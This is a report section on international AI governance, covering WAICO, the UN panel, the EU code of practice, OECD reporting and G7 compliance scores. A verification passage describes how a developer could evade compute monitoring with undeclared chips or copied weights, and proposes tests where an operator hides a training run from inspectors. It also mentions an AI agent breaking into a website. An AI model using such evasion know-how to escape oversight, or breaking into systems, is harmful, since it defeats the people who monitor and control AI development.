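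The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI (RCC, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). According to Klerk.ru, it will also help countries share technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine.

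This is mostly a programme for spreading AI. None of these accounts mentions a duty to test a frontier model, report an incident or shut anything down. A treaty that creates an organisation can require very little of its members beyond membership. Judging by these descriptions, the non-binding Paris Call places more demands on developers.

The organisation could still matter for oversight later. Its headquarters is planned for Shanghai, and one of its members, China, has some of the world's most capable AI developers. At the Beijing summit, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power and models, and for members to counter the military use of AI. An Iranian official said some members welcomed the idea of the department, according to a Mehr news agency report relayed by the Tehran Times. If members can still propose departments, one for testing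 models is at least possible, though China would have to accept foreign scrutiny of its companies.

### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two universal bodies by resolution in August 2025. A resolution needs no ratification, so all 193 members were included at once. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's risks and benefits each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

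Neither body can make rules for developers. The panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and its mandate excludes military AI. The panel has no right to see unreleased models, so it relies largely on what developers publish about them.

The resolution passed without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members and lost by 117 votes to 2. The panel could start work despite US opposition, and that is probably the main advantage of a resolution.

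### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that does.

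Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework that describes which risks it will accept and gives the Commission a report on each model. It also generally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified ones and found none. These exceptions are much narrower than the Paris Call's "where appropriate". The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

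More than two dozen companies signed in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

A company has to obey the law whether or not it signs the code. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties as OpenAI, which did, for a comparable model sold in Europe. OpenAI can point to the code to show that it meets those duties, while Meta has to show this in its own way. The Commission warned that companies that have not signed might receive more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

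Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3 percent of its turnover is only €3 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

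This arrangement gives companies a reason to sign that the Paris Call lacks. Google stayed off the first Paris list with no obvious consequences, but staying out of the code would have meant more paperwork and less certainty. Signing the code is still some evidence of a company's attitude, though weaker evidence than if there were no such incentive.

Most of the code's force comes from the size of the European market. A developer can avoid the rules by not offering a model there, and other countries don't automatically benefit from the reports developers send to Brussels.

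A G7-level coalition has no common legislature, so it could not copy the arrangement exactly. But its members could agree on one code and then each pass a law that accepts compliance with the code as proof of good practice. Canada and France, for example, could do this without a treaty, and a developer could prepare one set of documents for both. The hard part would be keeping the national laws consistent over time.

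### Hard and soft law

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal describe these mixtures by rating an agreement on obligation (whether it is legally binding), precision (how clearly it states what the parties must do) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and carry it out). Hard law is strong on all three. Soft law is weaker on at least one, so softness varies by degree, and a treaty can be soft too.

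| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | None in law | Low | None |
| Hiroshima code with its reporting framework | None in law | Moderate | Slight: the OECD collects answers |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force | Low | Weak: a conference of the parties |
| EU AI Act with its code | Binding law | High | Strong: the Commission and EU courts |
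| Chemical Weapons Convention | Binding | High | Strong: an inspectorate |

These ratings are rough, but they show that governments can strengthen an agreement without changing its legal form. Without needing parliamentary approval, the Paris signatories could add definitions and a deadline for reporting incidents, which would raise precision, or ask the OECD to run their repository, which would add some delegation.

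Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law makes promises more credible, partly because governments lose more by breaking them. With a court or an agency, the parties also don't need to foresee every dispute. But hard law takes longer to negotiate, and governments lose some control over their own decisions, which Abbott and Snidal call "sovereignty costs". Soft law is quicker to negotiate, leaves governments more control, and lets them learn before they commit.

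A frontier AI treaty would limit some countries' sovereignty much more than others'. Norway would give up little by letting an international body inspect frontier developers, while the United States would be opening its most valuable companies to foreign inspectors. This helps explain why small states ask for binding rules and the United States prefers its own arrangements.

Their theory makes two conflicting predictions about AI. It predicts that governments will prefer soft law under uncertainty, and few people can say which tests will matter in three years. But it also predicts that governments will prefer hard law when cooperation is very valuable and cheating is both tempting and harmful to others. A secret attempt to build a much stronger model fits that description well.

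Treaty drafters have partly resolved the conflict by making the main duty binding and putting the technical details in a part that is easier to change. Under the Montreal Protocol, if the parties fail to reach consensus, they can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them. An AI treaty could update its list of required tests in the same way. The Council of Europe convention has no such procedure for its main text, and one reluctant party can hold up an amendment indefinitely.

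### How long each one takes

| Instrument | Starting point | Text ready | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Evian lunch, 17 June 2026 | 9 November 2026 (145 days) | On signing |
| WAICO agreement | China's proposal, 26 July 2025 | 16 July 2026 (355 days) | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | AI Act in force, 1 August 2024 | 10 July 2025 (343 days) | Fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | Negotiations from spring 2022 | 17 May 2024 (about two years) | Not by 23 October 2026 |

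Drafters began work on the convention before ChatGPT existed, and about four and a half years later, in October 2026, it still had no legal force. A government that wanted binding rules for the models of 2026 could hardly have relied on it.

This comparison makes the Paris Call look slightly better than it should. The Call could draw on earlier texts, but the convention's negotiators had no earlier AI treaty to work from. The Call also took effect quickly because it created no legal obligations that had to enter into force. A fairer measure would be the time until a developer changes its behaviour, and the Call has no result on that measure yet.

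Treaties can also be quick. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986, the Soviet authorities gave no public warning for two days, by which time Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it entered into force on 27 October. That was 184 days after the explosion, only 39 more than the Paris Call took.

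### Do soft texts lead to binding ones?

The Chernobyl case supports the claim that soft texts lead to treaties. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published voluntary guidelines on which accidents to report and what information to send. When the Chernobyl disaster made governments willing to accept a duty to report, their lawyers could use those guidelines as a starting point. Scientific bodies can help in a similar way. The UN's climate panel, created in 1988, published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention two years later.

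The evidence from AI is weaker. Companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The EU code made frameworks a commitment in July 2025, and a California law made them compulsory for large developers that September. But EU legislators had agreed on the AI Act before Seoul, so the promises may have affected the details more than the decision to legislate.

Critics argue the opposite, that a voluntary text relieves the pressure for a binding one. Their usual example is the 1992 Rio summit, where governments could not agree on a forest treaty and instead adopted principles described in their title as "non-legally binding". There is still no global forest treaty. This does not show that the principles displaced one, because the treaty negotiations had already failed, and without the principles there might have been no agreement at all.

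Canada is a closer case. Its government launched a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023 as a stopgap until Parliament passed an AI bill. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended, but the code stayed in place. Domestic politics caused the bill's failure, but the code probably made it easier for the next government to take its time legislating.

I would be surprised if either claim held in general.

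The nuclear guidelines had three unusual advantages. They were specific, an agency with permanent staff maintained them, and a disaster followed within about a year. A convener can aim for the first two by writing a declaration in clauses that lawyers could later copy into a treaty and by giving someone the job of keeping those clauses up to date.

### What a verifying agency would need

The twenty states behind the Call for Control wanted the UN to explore an institution that could enable verification. Researchers and developers had already proposed several such institutions. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the IAEA. For systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, this body would carry out inspections, require audits and restrict how developers could use their models.

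*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether Japan, for example, had adequate rules and enforced them on Japanese developers. Members would not import AI products from countries that failed, or export key components such as chips to them. This suits treaties, since their parties are states. The inspectors also would not need to handle secret models. The arrangement works less well if a government is helping a developer to cheat.

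Any agency would need a rule based on something it can measure. Computing power is the most popular choice because large training runs are hard to hide. Suppose a treaty banned unlicensed training above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer using advanced chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 32,000 of them to reach the limit in 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales could all reveal a site of that size.

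Finding the building does not reveal whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give a record of the training to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. The inspectors would also need a reliable count of the chips, or a developer could train a forbidden model on undeclared ones.

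*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends combining several verification methods, from chip security features to whistleblower protections, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. Much of the technology still needs development, as well as testing by people trying to break it.

Counting chips also misses some of the danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually permit stronger models. A finished model can be copied onto a few storage drives, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. An agency that watched only training would not have noticed an AI agent breaking into a website. It would need incident reports and access to the developer's logs to detect that.

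Arms control shows that states can evade binding agreements, with or without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty without inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after ratifying it. IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared sites and missed much of a secret nuclear programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on stronger inspections, which each state has to accept separately.

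The nuclear comparison is weakest on who accepts inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency on those terms would thoroughly inspect countries such as Norway but hardly inspect the United States and China. It would instead have to begin with those two countries, which have the most to hide, and neither has offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

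A smaller group of countries could test inspection methods without a treaty. Finland or Norway could invite Canadian and French inspectors into a data centre, ask its operator to hide a training run from them, and see whether they find it. The operator would have to agree, and its customers would want their data protected. But the exercise would give future negotiators better evidence than they have now about what inspectors can detect.

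## Checking that commitments are kept

Nobody inspects developers on behalf of the G7 or the Paris signatories. Anyone checking whether a signatory kept its promise has to rely on weaker evidence: companies' reports about themselves, joint exercises by government testing institutes, and researchers' scores based on public documents.

### Companies reporting on themselves

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Italy asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies adopt the Hiroshima code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and opened it to everyone in February 2025.

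The questionnaire's seven parts cover risk assessment, security, transparency, internal governance, labels for AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. In most answers, a company describes its practices, such as how it tests a system before release or what it does after an incident. There is no pass mark, so a developer that tests for two days and one that tests for two months can both give a complete answer.

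In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, with different questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that only use them. It also covers AI agents and is easier for small firms to complete.

The OECD does not review or verify organisations' reports before publishing them. Participating organisations appear under a Hiroshima brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. If a company claimed to have an incident team that did not exist, detecting the false claim would depend on someone such as a former employee or a journalist.

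The first batch of reports came from 19 organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The table counts the entries on the OECD's public list at the end of November 2026.

| Reports | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| All organisations | 25 | 35 |
| French | 0 | 10 |
| Japanese | 9 | 8 |
| American | 7 | 7 |
| British or Italian | 0 | 0 |
| Companies that signed the Paris Call | 3 | 4 |

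All the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new version. Without the French organisations, the total would have been 25 in both years. The newcomers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a marketplace for freelancers. Neither is a frontier developer, though their reports may be useful to similar organisations.

Among the large developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Google probably did too, since each year has one unnamed American entry and, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the OECD's analysis of the first reports covered Google. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are missing from both years.

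Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI all promised in May to use the new version, but by 30 November Amazon and SoftBank had not reported again, and Mistral AI had never reported. Only about 20 of the roughly 55 organisations that made this promise had kept it. The others are not strictly late, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and only encourages yearly updates.

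The OECD found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Because the organisations supplied the evidence themselves, it shows which practices they want to be known for but not how well they carry them out.

### The network of testing institutes

Government institutes could check some of these claims, because several institutes have tested unreleased models. Ten members set up an international network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

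The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, presented the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, so the network's old name no longer fitted two of its most important members.

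The network has run three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model on two software platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from Britain. NIST, the American standards agency, published lessons about method but not the model's scores. That was reasonable for a trial run, because institutes that get different results from the same model need to know whether the cause is the model or their own settings.

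The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. A developer that tests only in English could therefore overestimate the safety of a model it sells in Kenya.

The third joint testing exercise covered AI agents. Its results came out in July 2025, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

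The United States is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. One list is in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the other is from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). But the United States is still a member of the network, which completed its first guide to good practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

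The guide is for third-party evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its subjects include choosing a test that fits its purpose, keeping results comparable, and getting a model's best performance. Comparable results would help the Paris signatories in particular, because a developer can report a model's success rate after one attempt or after ten.

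Members also published their own advice. The Canadian institute argues for disclosing as much as possible about tests, except for details such as weapons data and ways to defeat safeguards. The French institute recommends that evaluators with little time first identify the decision a test should inform, then start with quick tests and go deeper only if those find something.

All of this improves testing, but none of the three exercises was designed to judge whether a developer had kept a promise. The network also can't require developers to provide models for testing. Its members depend on their own arrangements with developers, which the US government can interrupt.

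### What stands behind the Paris Call

No published text gives the Paris Call a body, a budget or a deadline. According to ABC Color, the evaluation framework is supposed to draw on existing arrangements and the network for now.

A practical problem with that plan is that Canada and France are the only signatory states that belong to the network in their own right. Finland and the Netherlands are represented through the EU, while Bahrain and Norway have no seat. The other eight members, including the United States and Japan, are not on the Canadian list of signatories. Someone would have to ask them to let the network help with a framework they have not endorsed, and they might agree.

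One official could handle basic follow-up by sending the ten companies the same questions every November, such as which outside evaluator tested their latest model and for how long, and publishing the answers, including which questions each company left blank. The French foreign ministry or LawZero, the Canadian research group that signed the Call, could do this without anyone else's permission.

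### Scoring governments

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has published yearly compliance reports since 1996. Volunteers choose about 20 of the leaders' commitments, search public documents and news reports, and score each of the seven countries and the EU. Full compliance earns +1, partial compliance 0, and failure −1. The group converts the average to a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50 percent.

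In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) reports that compliance on this scale averages 92 percent for AI commitments, against 78 percent for commitments on all subjects. Kirton, who directs the group, concludes that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise at summits.

The evidence for that is thin, because the average covers only four of the 32 AI commitments leaders had made, one each from the summits of 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The 2019 commitment, to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", scored 100 percent, but it is hard to see how a government could fail to keep it. A larger set of 22 digital commitments averages only 74 percent, according to *G7 France*, a volume on the Evian summit.

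| Summit | Commitments scored | Overall score | AI commitments among them |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hiroshima 2023 | 20 of 653 | 96% | None |
| Apulia 2024 | 20 of 469 | 92% | Inclusive AI at work: 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 20 of 148 | 80% | AI for small firms: 88%; AI in energy systems: 88% |

The figures come from the *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024), the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). The Hiroshima AI Process is not among the 20 commitments in the 2023 summit report, so the group must have produced the 2023 score in Kirton's average separately. None of the three AI commitments in the table concerns oversight of frontier models.

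The scores are better at showing change, because the same organisation applies the same scale twice a year. On the Apulia commitments, the United States scored 95 percent in December 2024 and 75 percent in May 2025, after President Trump had taken office. Every other member's score held steady or improved, which suggests that the change of government caused much of the fall.

### When high compliance means little

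In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against reading much into figures like these. Governments often promise what they were going to do anyway, and then comply almost perfectly without enforcement.

One measure of an agreement's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a government already tests 10 models a year. If it promises to test 10 and does, compliance is 100 percent but nothing has changed. If it promises 30 and tests 24, compliance falls to 80 percent, but it tests 14 more models than before.

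Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement, because there is more to gain by breaking them. A developer gains almost nothing by refusing to publish a list of principles, but it could gain many customers by releasing a model while its rivals keep a promise to wait three months.

In their Apulia commitment on AI, G7 leaders promised to try to make it promote "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work. Under the scoring rules Rudolph and MacKellar used, a government earned full marks for four "strong actions" at home or abroad, such as funding research on how AI will change jobs, adding AI to the school curriculum or starting a retraining programme. Seven of the eight members got full marks and France got half, for an average of 94 percent.

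Most rich countries would probably take four such actions in eleven months without a summit. Scoring Australia and Spain, which are outside the G7, by the same rules would be a simple test. If they also reached about 94 percent, the promise made little difference. The group scores only G7 members, so its reports don't allow this comparison.

Some harder promises fit the theory too. The lowest score for Kananaskis, 31 percent, went to a promise that required a specific product, a roadmap for critical minerals markets with criteria for a minimum standard. But governments can keep a precise promise if they want the result enough. At Apulia, the G7 promised to provide Ukraine with about $50 billion in extra funding by the end of 2024, and all eight members got full marks.

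Downs and his co-authors were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who thought that most governments try to keep their agreements and fail mainly because the wording is unclear or they lack the means. On that view, help works better than punishment. Both explanations are plausible for AI. Kenya may need help to test a frontier model, whereas a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars probably doesn't.

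### Scoring companies on the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied the 16 companies that accepted eight voluntary commitments under the Biden administration. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

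The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, met four. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent in one place, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.)

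A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. It could protect its models well and say nothing about how, perhaps to avoid helping thieves.

High scores also don't necessarily show that the White House pledge changed what companies do. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither received the points anyway. All 16 met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. Companies already have a commercial reason to publicize those capabilities.

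Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, and both did so through their bilateral memorandums with the US AI Safety Institute. Those memorandums were the best evidence that any company had kept this part of a public pledge.

The study cannot show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, but the first group consisted mostly of leading developers, which may already have had the teams and documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did and what they would have done anyway. For the Paris Call, the report would come on 9 May 2027.

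They also recommend wording commitments more precisely and tailoring them to each company's business. The Paris Call's commitments are not tailored this way either, since a video company accepted the same clauses as OpenAI.

### Late frameworks and later revisions

The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, because companies had to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Twenty companies had signed by then, including four that joined after the summit. Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung were among the signatories missing from METR's count.

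Some frameworks were incomplete. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

It is harder to judge whether a company follows its framework. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without full safety information. Google had published a short model card about three weeks after the release and more detail later, and it said it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul text calls for transparency but sets no deadline for publication, so neither side could prove its case.

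Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. On a checklist that records only whether a framework exists, OpenAI would score the same before and after the revision. Outsiders have to compare the versions line by line and judge whether a change reflects better knowledge or competitive pressure.

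### What the Financial Action Task Force does differently

An informal body can check promises much more thoroughly than this. G7 leaders founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight money laundering, and it issued forty recommendations the next year. It has no treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories now accept its standards, mostly through regional partner bodies.

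Countries examine each other. A team of specialists from several governments reads a country's laws, then visits for about two weeks to question officials, police and banks. The team rates whether the laws meet the FATF's recommendations and, separately, whether they work. A country with an excellent law on suspicious payments could still do badly if nobody has ever been prosecuted under it. The members discuss the draft report before the FATF publishes it.

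The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they fix them. The worst cases go on a blacklist, which in 2025 consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks treat customers in listed countries as riskier.

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimate that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after a country is grey-listed. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), Julia Morse finds that such pressure led governments to pass laws against financing terrorism.

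However, passing laws is easier than using them to stop crime. In 2022 the FATF reported that compliance with its recommendations on paper had risen from 36 to 76 percent in ten years, but results in practice lagged behind. Ronald Pol, a critic of the system, estimated in 2020 that it affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. The estimate is rough because criminal finances are hard to measure, but even a figure many times higher would be disappointing.

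Critics also object to the harm done to customers in poor countries. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of them, including charities and people who send money home, because checking them costs more than they bring in. Powerful countries seem less likely to be put on the grey list. In 2016 the United States received the lowest rating for identifying the real owners of companies but was not listed.

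| Condition | Money laundering | Frontier AI at G7 level |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Forty recommendations with ratings | Hiroshima code and Paris Call, without ratings |
| Permanent staff | A secretariat at the OECD | OECD staff collect Hiroshima reports |
| Outside check | Specialists from other countries | None |
| Public list | Countries that fall short | Organisations that sent a report |
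| Penalty | Banks and investors pull back | Bad publicity |
| Leading powers | The United States and China are members | Neither signed the Paris Call |

The missing penalty is the hardest part to add. Insurers could charge more to cover a developer that refuses outside tests, and large customers could refuse to buy from it. But a hospital that needs a frontier model has perhaps five suppliers to choose from, while a bank that avoids Myanmar can still deal with nearly 200 other countries. If two of the five suppliers failed a review, many of their customers would probably stay with them.

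The FATF also judges countries, while the main risks in AI come from companies. Its method would still suit the promises that governments made in Paris. For example, Dutch and Norwegian officials could visit Ottawa for a week, send a test complaint through Canada's whistleblower channel and publish how long the reply took. They would not need access to an AI model, though the visit would not reveal whether a model is dangerous.

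A convener should also expect peer review to take time. The FATF published its first list of uncooperative jurisdictions in June 2000, eleven years after its founding, and none of the 15 jurisdictions listed was an FATF member.

### How a coalition declines

Governments rarely announce that they have lost interest in a declaration, and the early signs are usually small. The total number of participants can hide these signs. The OECD's list, for example, grew in 2026 even though nine of the previous year's organisations were missing. The number of leading developers that report is a better measure for oversight. It was four in 2026, including Google, and four or five in 2025, depending on whether Amazon counts as a leading developer.

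It is easier to notice that a follow-up meeting was never held than that the meetings have continued but changed their subject. The summit series that began at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. G7 leaders also shifted their emphasis away from risks. By Kirton's count, 21 of their 24 AI commitments in 2018 dealt with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in their main AI statement of 2025.

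Members can also reduce their involvement without formally leaving. The United States never resigned from the network of institutes, but it was absent from two joint tests, which people would notice only by comparing the lists of participants. For the Paris Call, similar signs would be a repository that still has no host a year from now, or companies that stop mentioning the Call in their safety reports.

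One way to keep a commitment from falling out of use unnoticed is to give it an expiry date. Until 2019 the FATF's mandate expired after a fixed number of years, so its members regularly had to decide whether it was worth keeping. The Paris Call's signatories never have to make that decision, so they might not notice that the Call has lapsed in practice.

### The 2027 presidencies

The G7 presidency passes from France to the United States on 1 January 2027. Kirton expects technology, with AI at its core, to be among Trump's priorities for the summit. The summit would probably focus more on building and selling AI than on restraining it. The American hosts would have no reason to follow up the Paris Call, and they could leave the French proposal for a G7 testing group off the agenda.

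The Hiroshima reporting framework has a better chance. The United States gives up nothing under it, several American companies use it, and the OECD can run another round whether or not the G7 host supports it. The next test is the OECD's second analysis, which will cover reports received by 1 September 2026.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in the same year and plans to make AI prominent on its agenda. Its government wants to advance international standards while encouraging uses of AI such as treating cancer and dementia, according to Libnanews (2026). The government has not published a draft text or said which standards it means.

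Only five of the 195 commitments that G20 leaders made at Johannesburg in November 2025 concerned AI, and Kirton calls most of those five unambitious. Any G20 text needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so a promise of mandatory testing is unlikely. Both might accept a common format for reporting incidents, since it would not oblige anyone to report.

Britain coordinates the network of institutes, holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and, if the usual rotation continues, takes over the G7 presidency in 2028. This gives it an unusual advantage, because it could start work on test methods in the G20 and continue it in the G7 without waiting for a new host to become interested.

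The Paris Call has no such sequence. Macron leaves office in May 2027, and the next signatory due to host the G7 is Canada, in 2032. Until then, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands or Norway would have to call a meeting on its own initiative, as France did in 2026.
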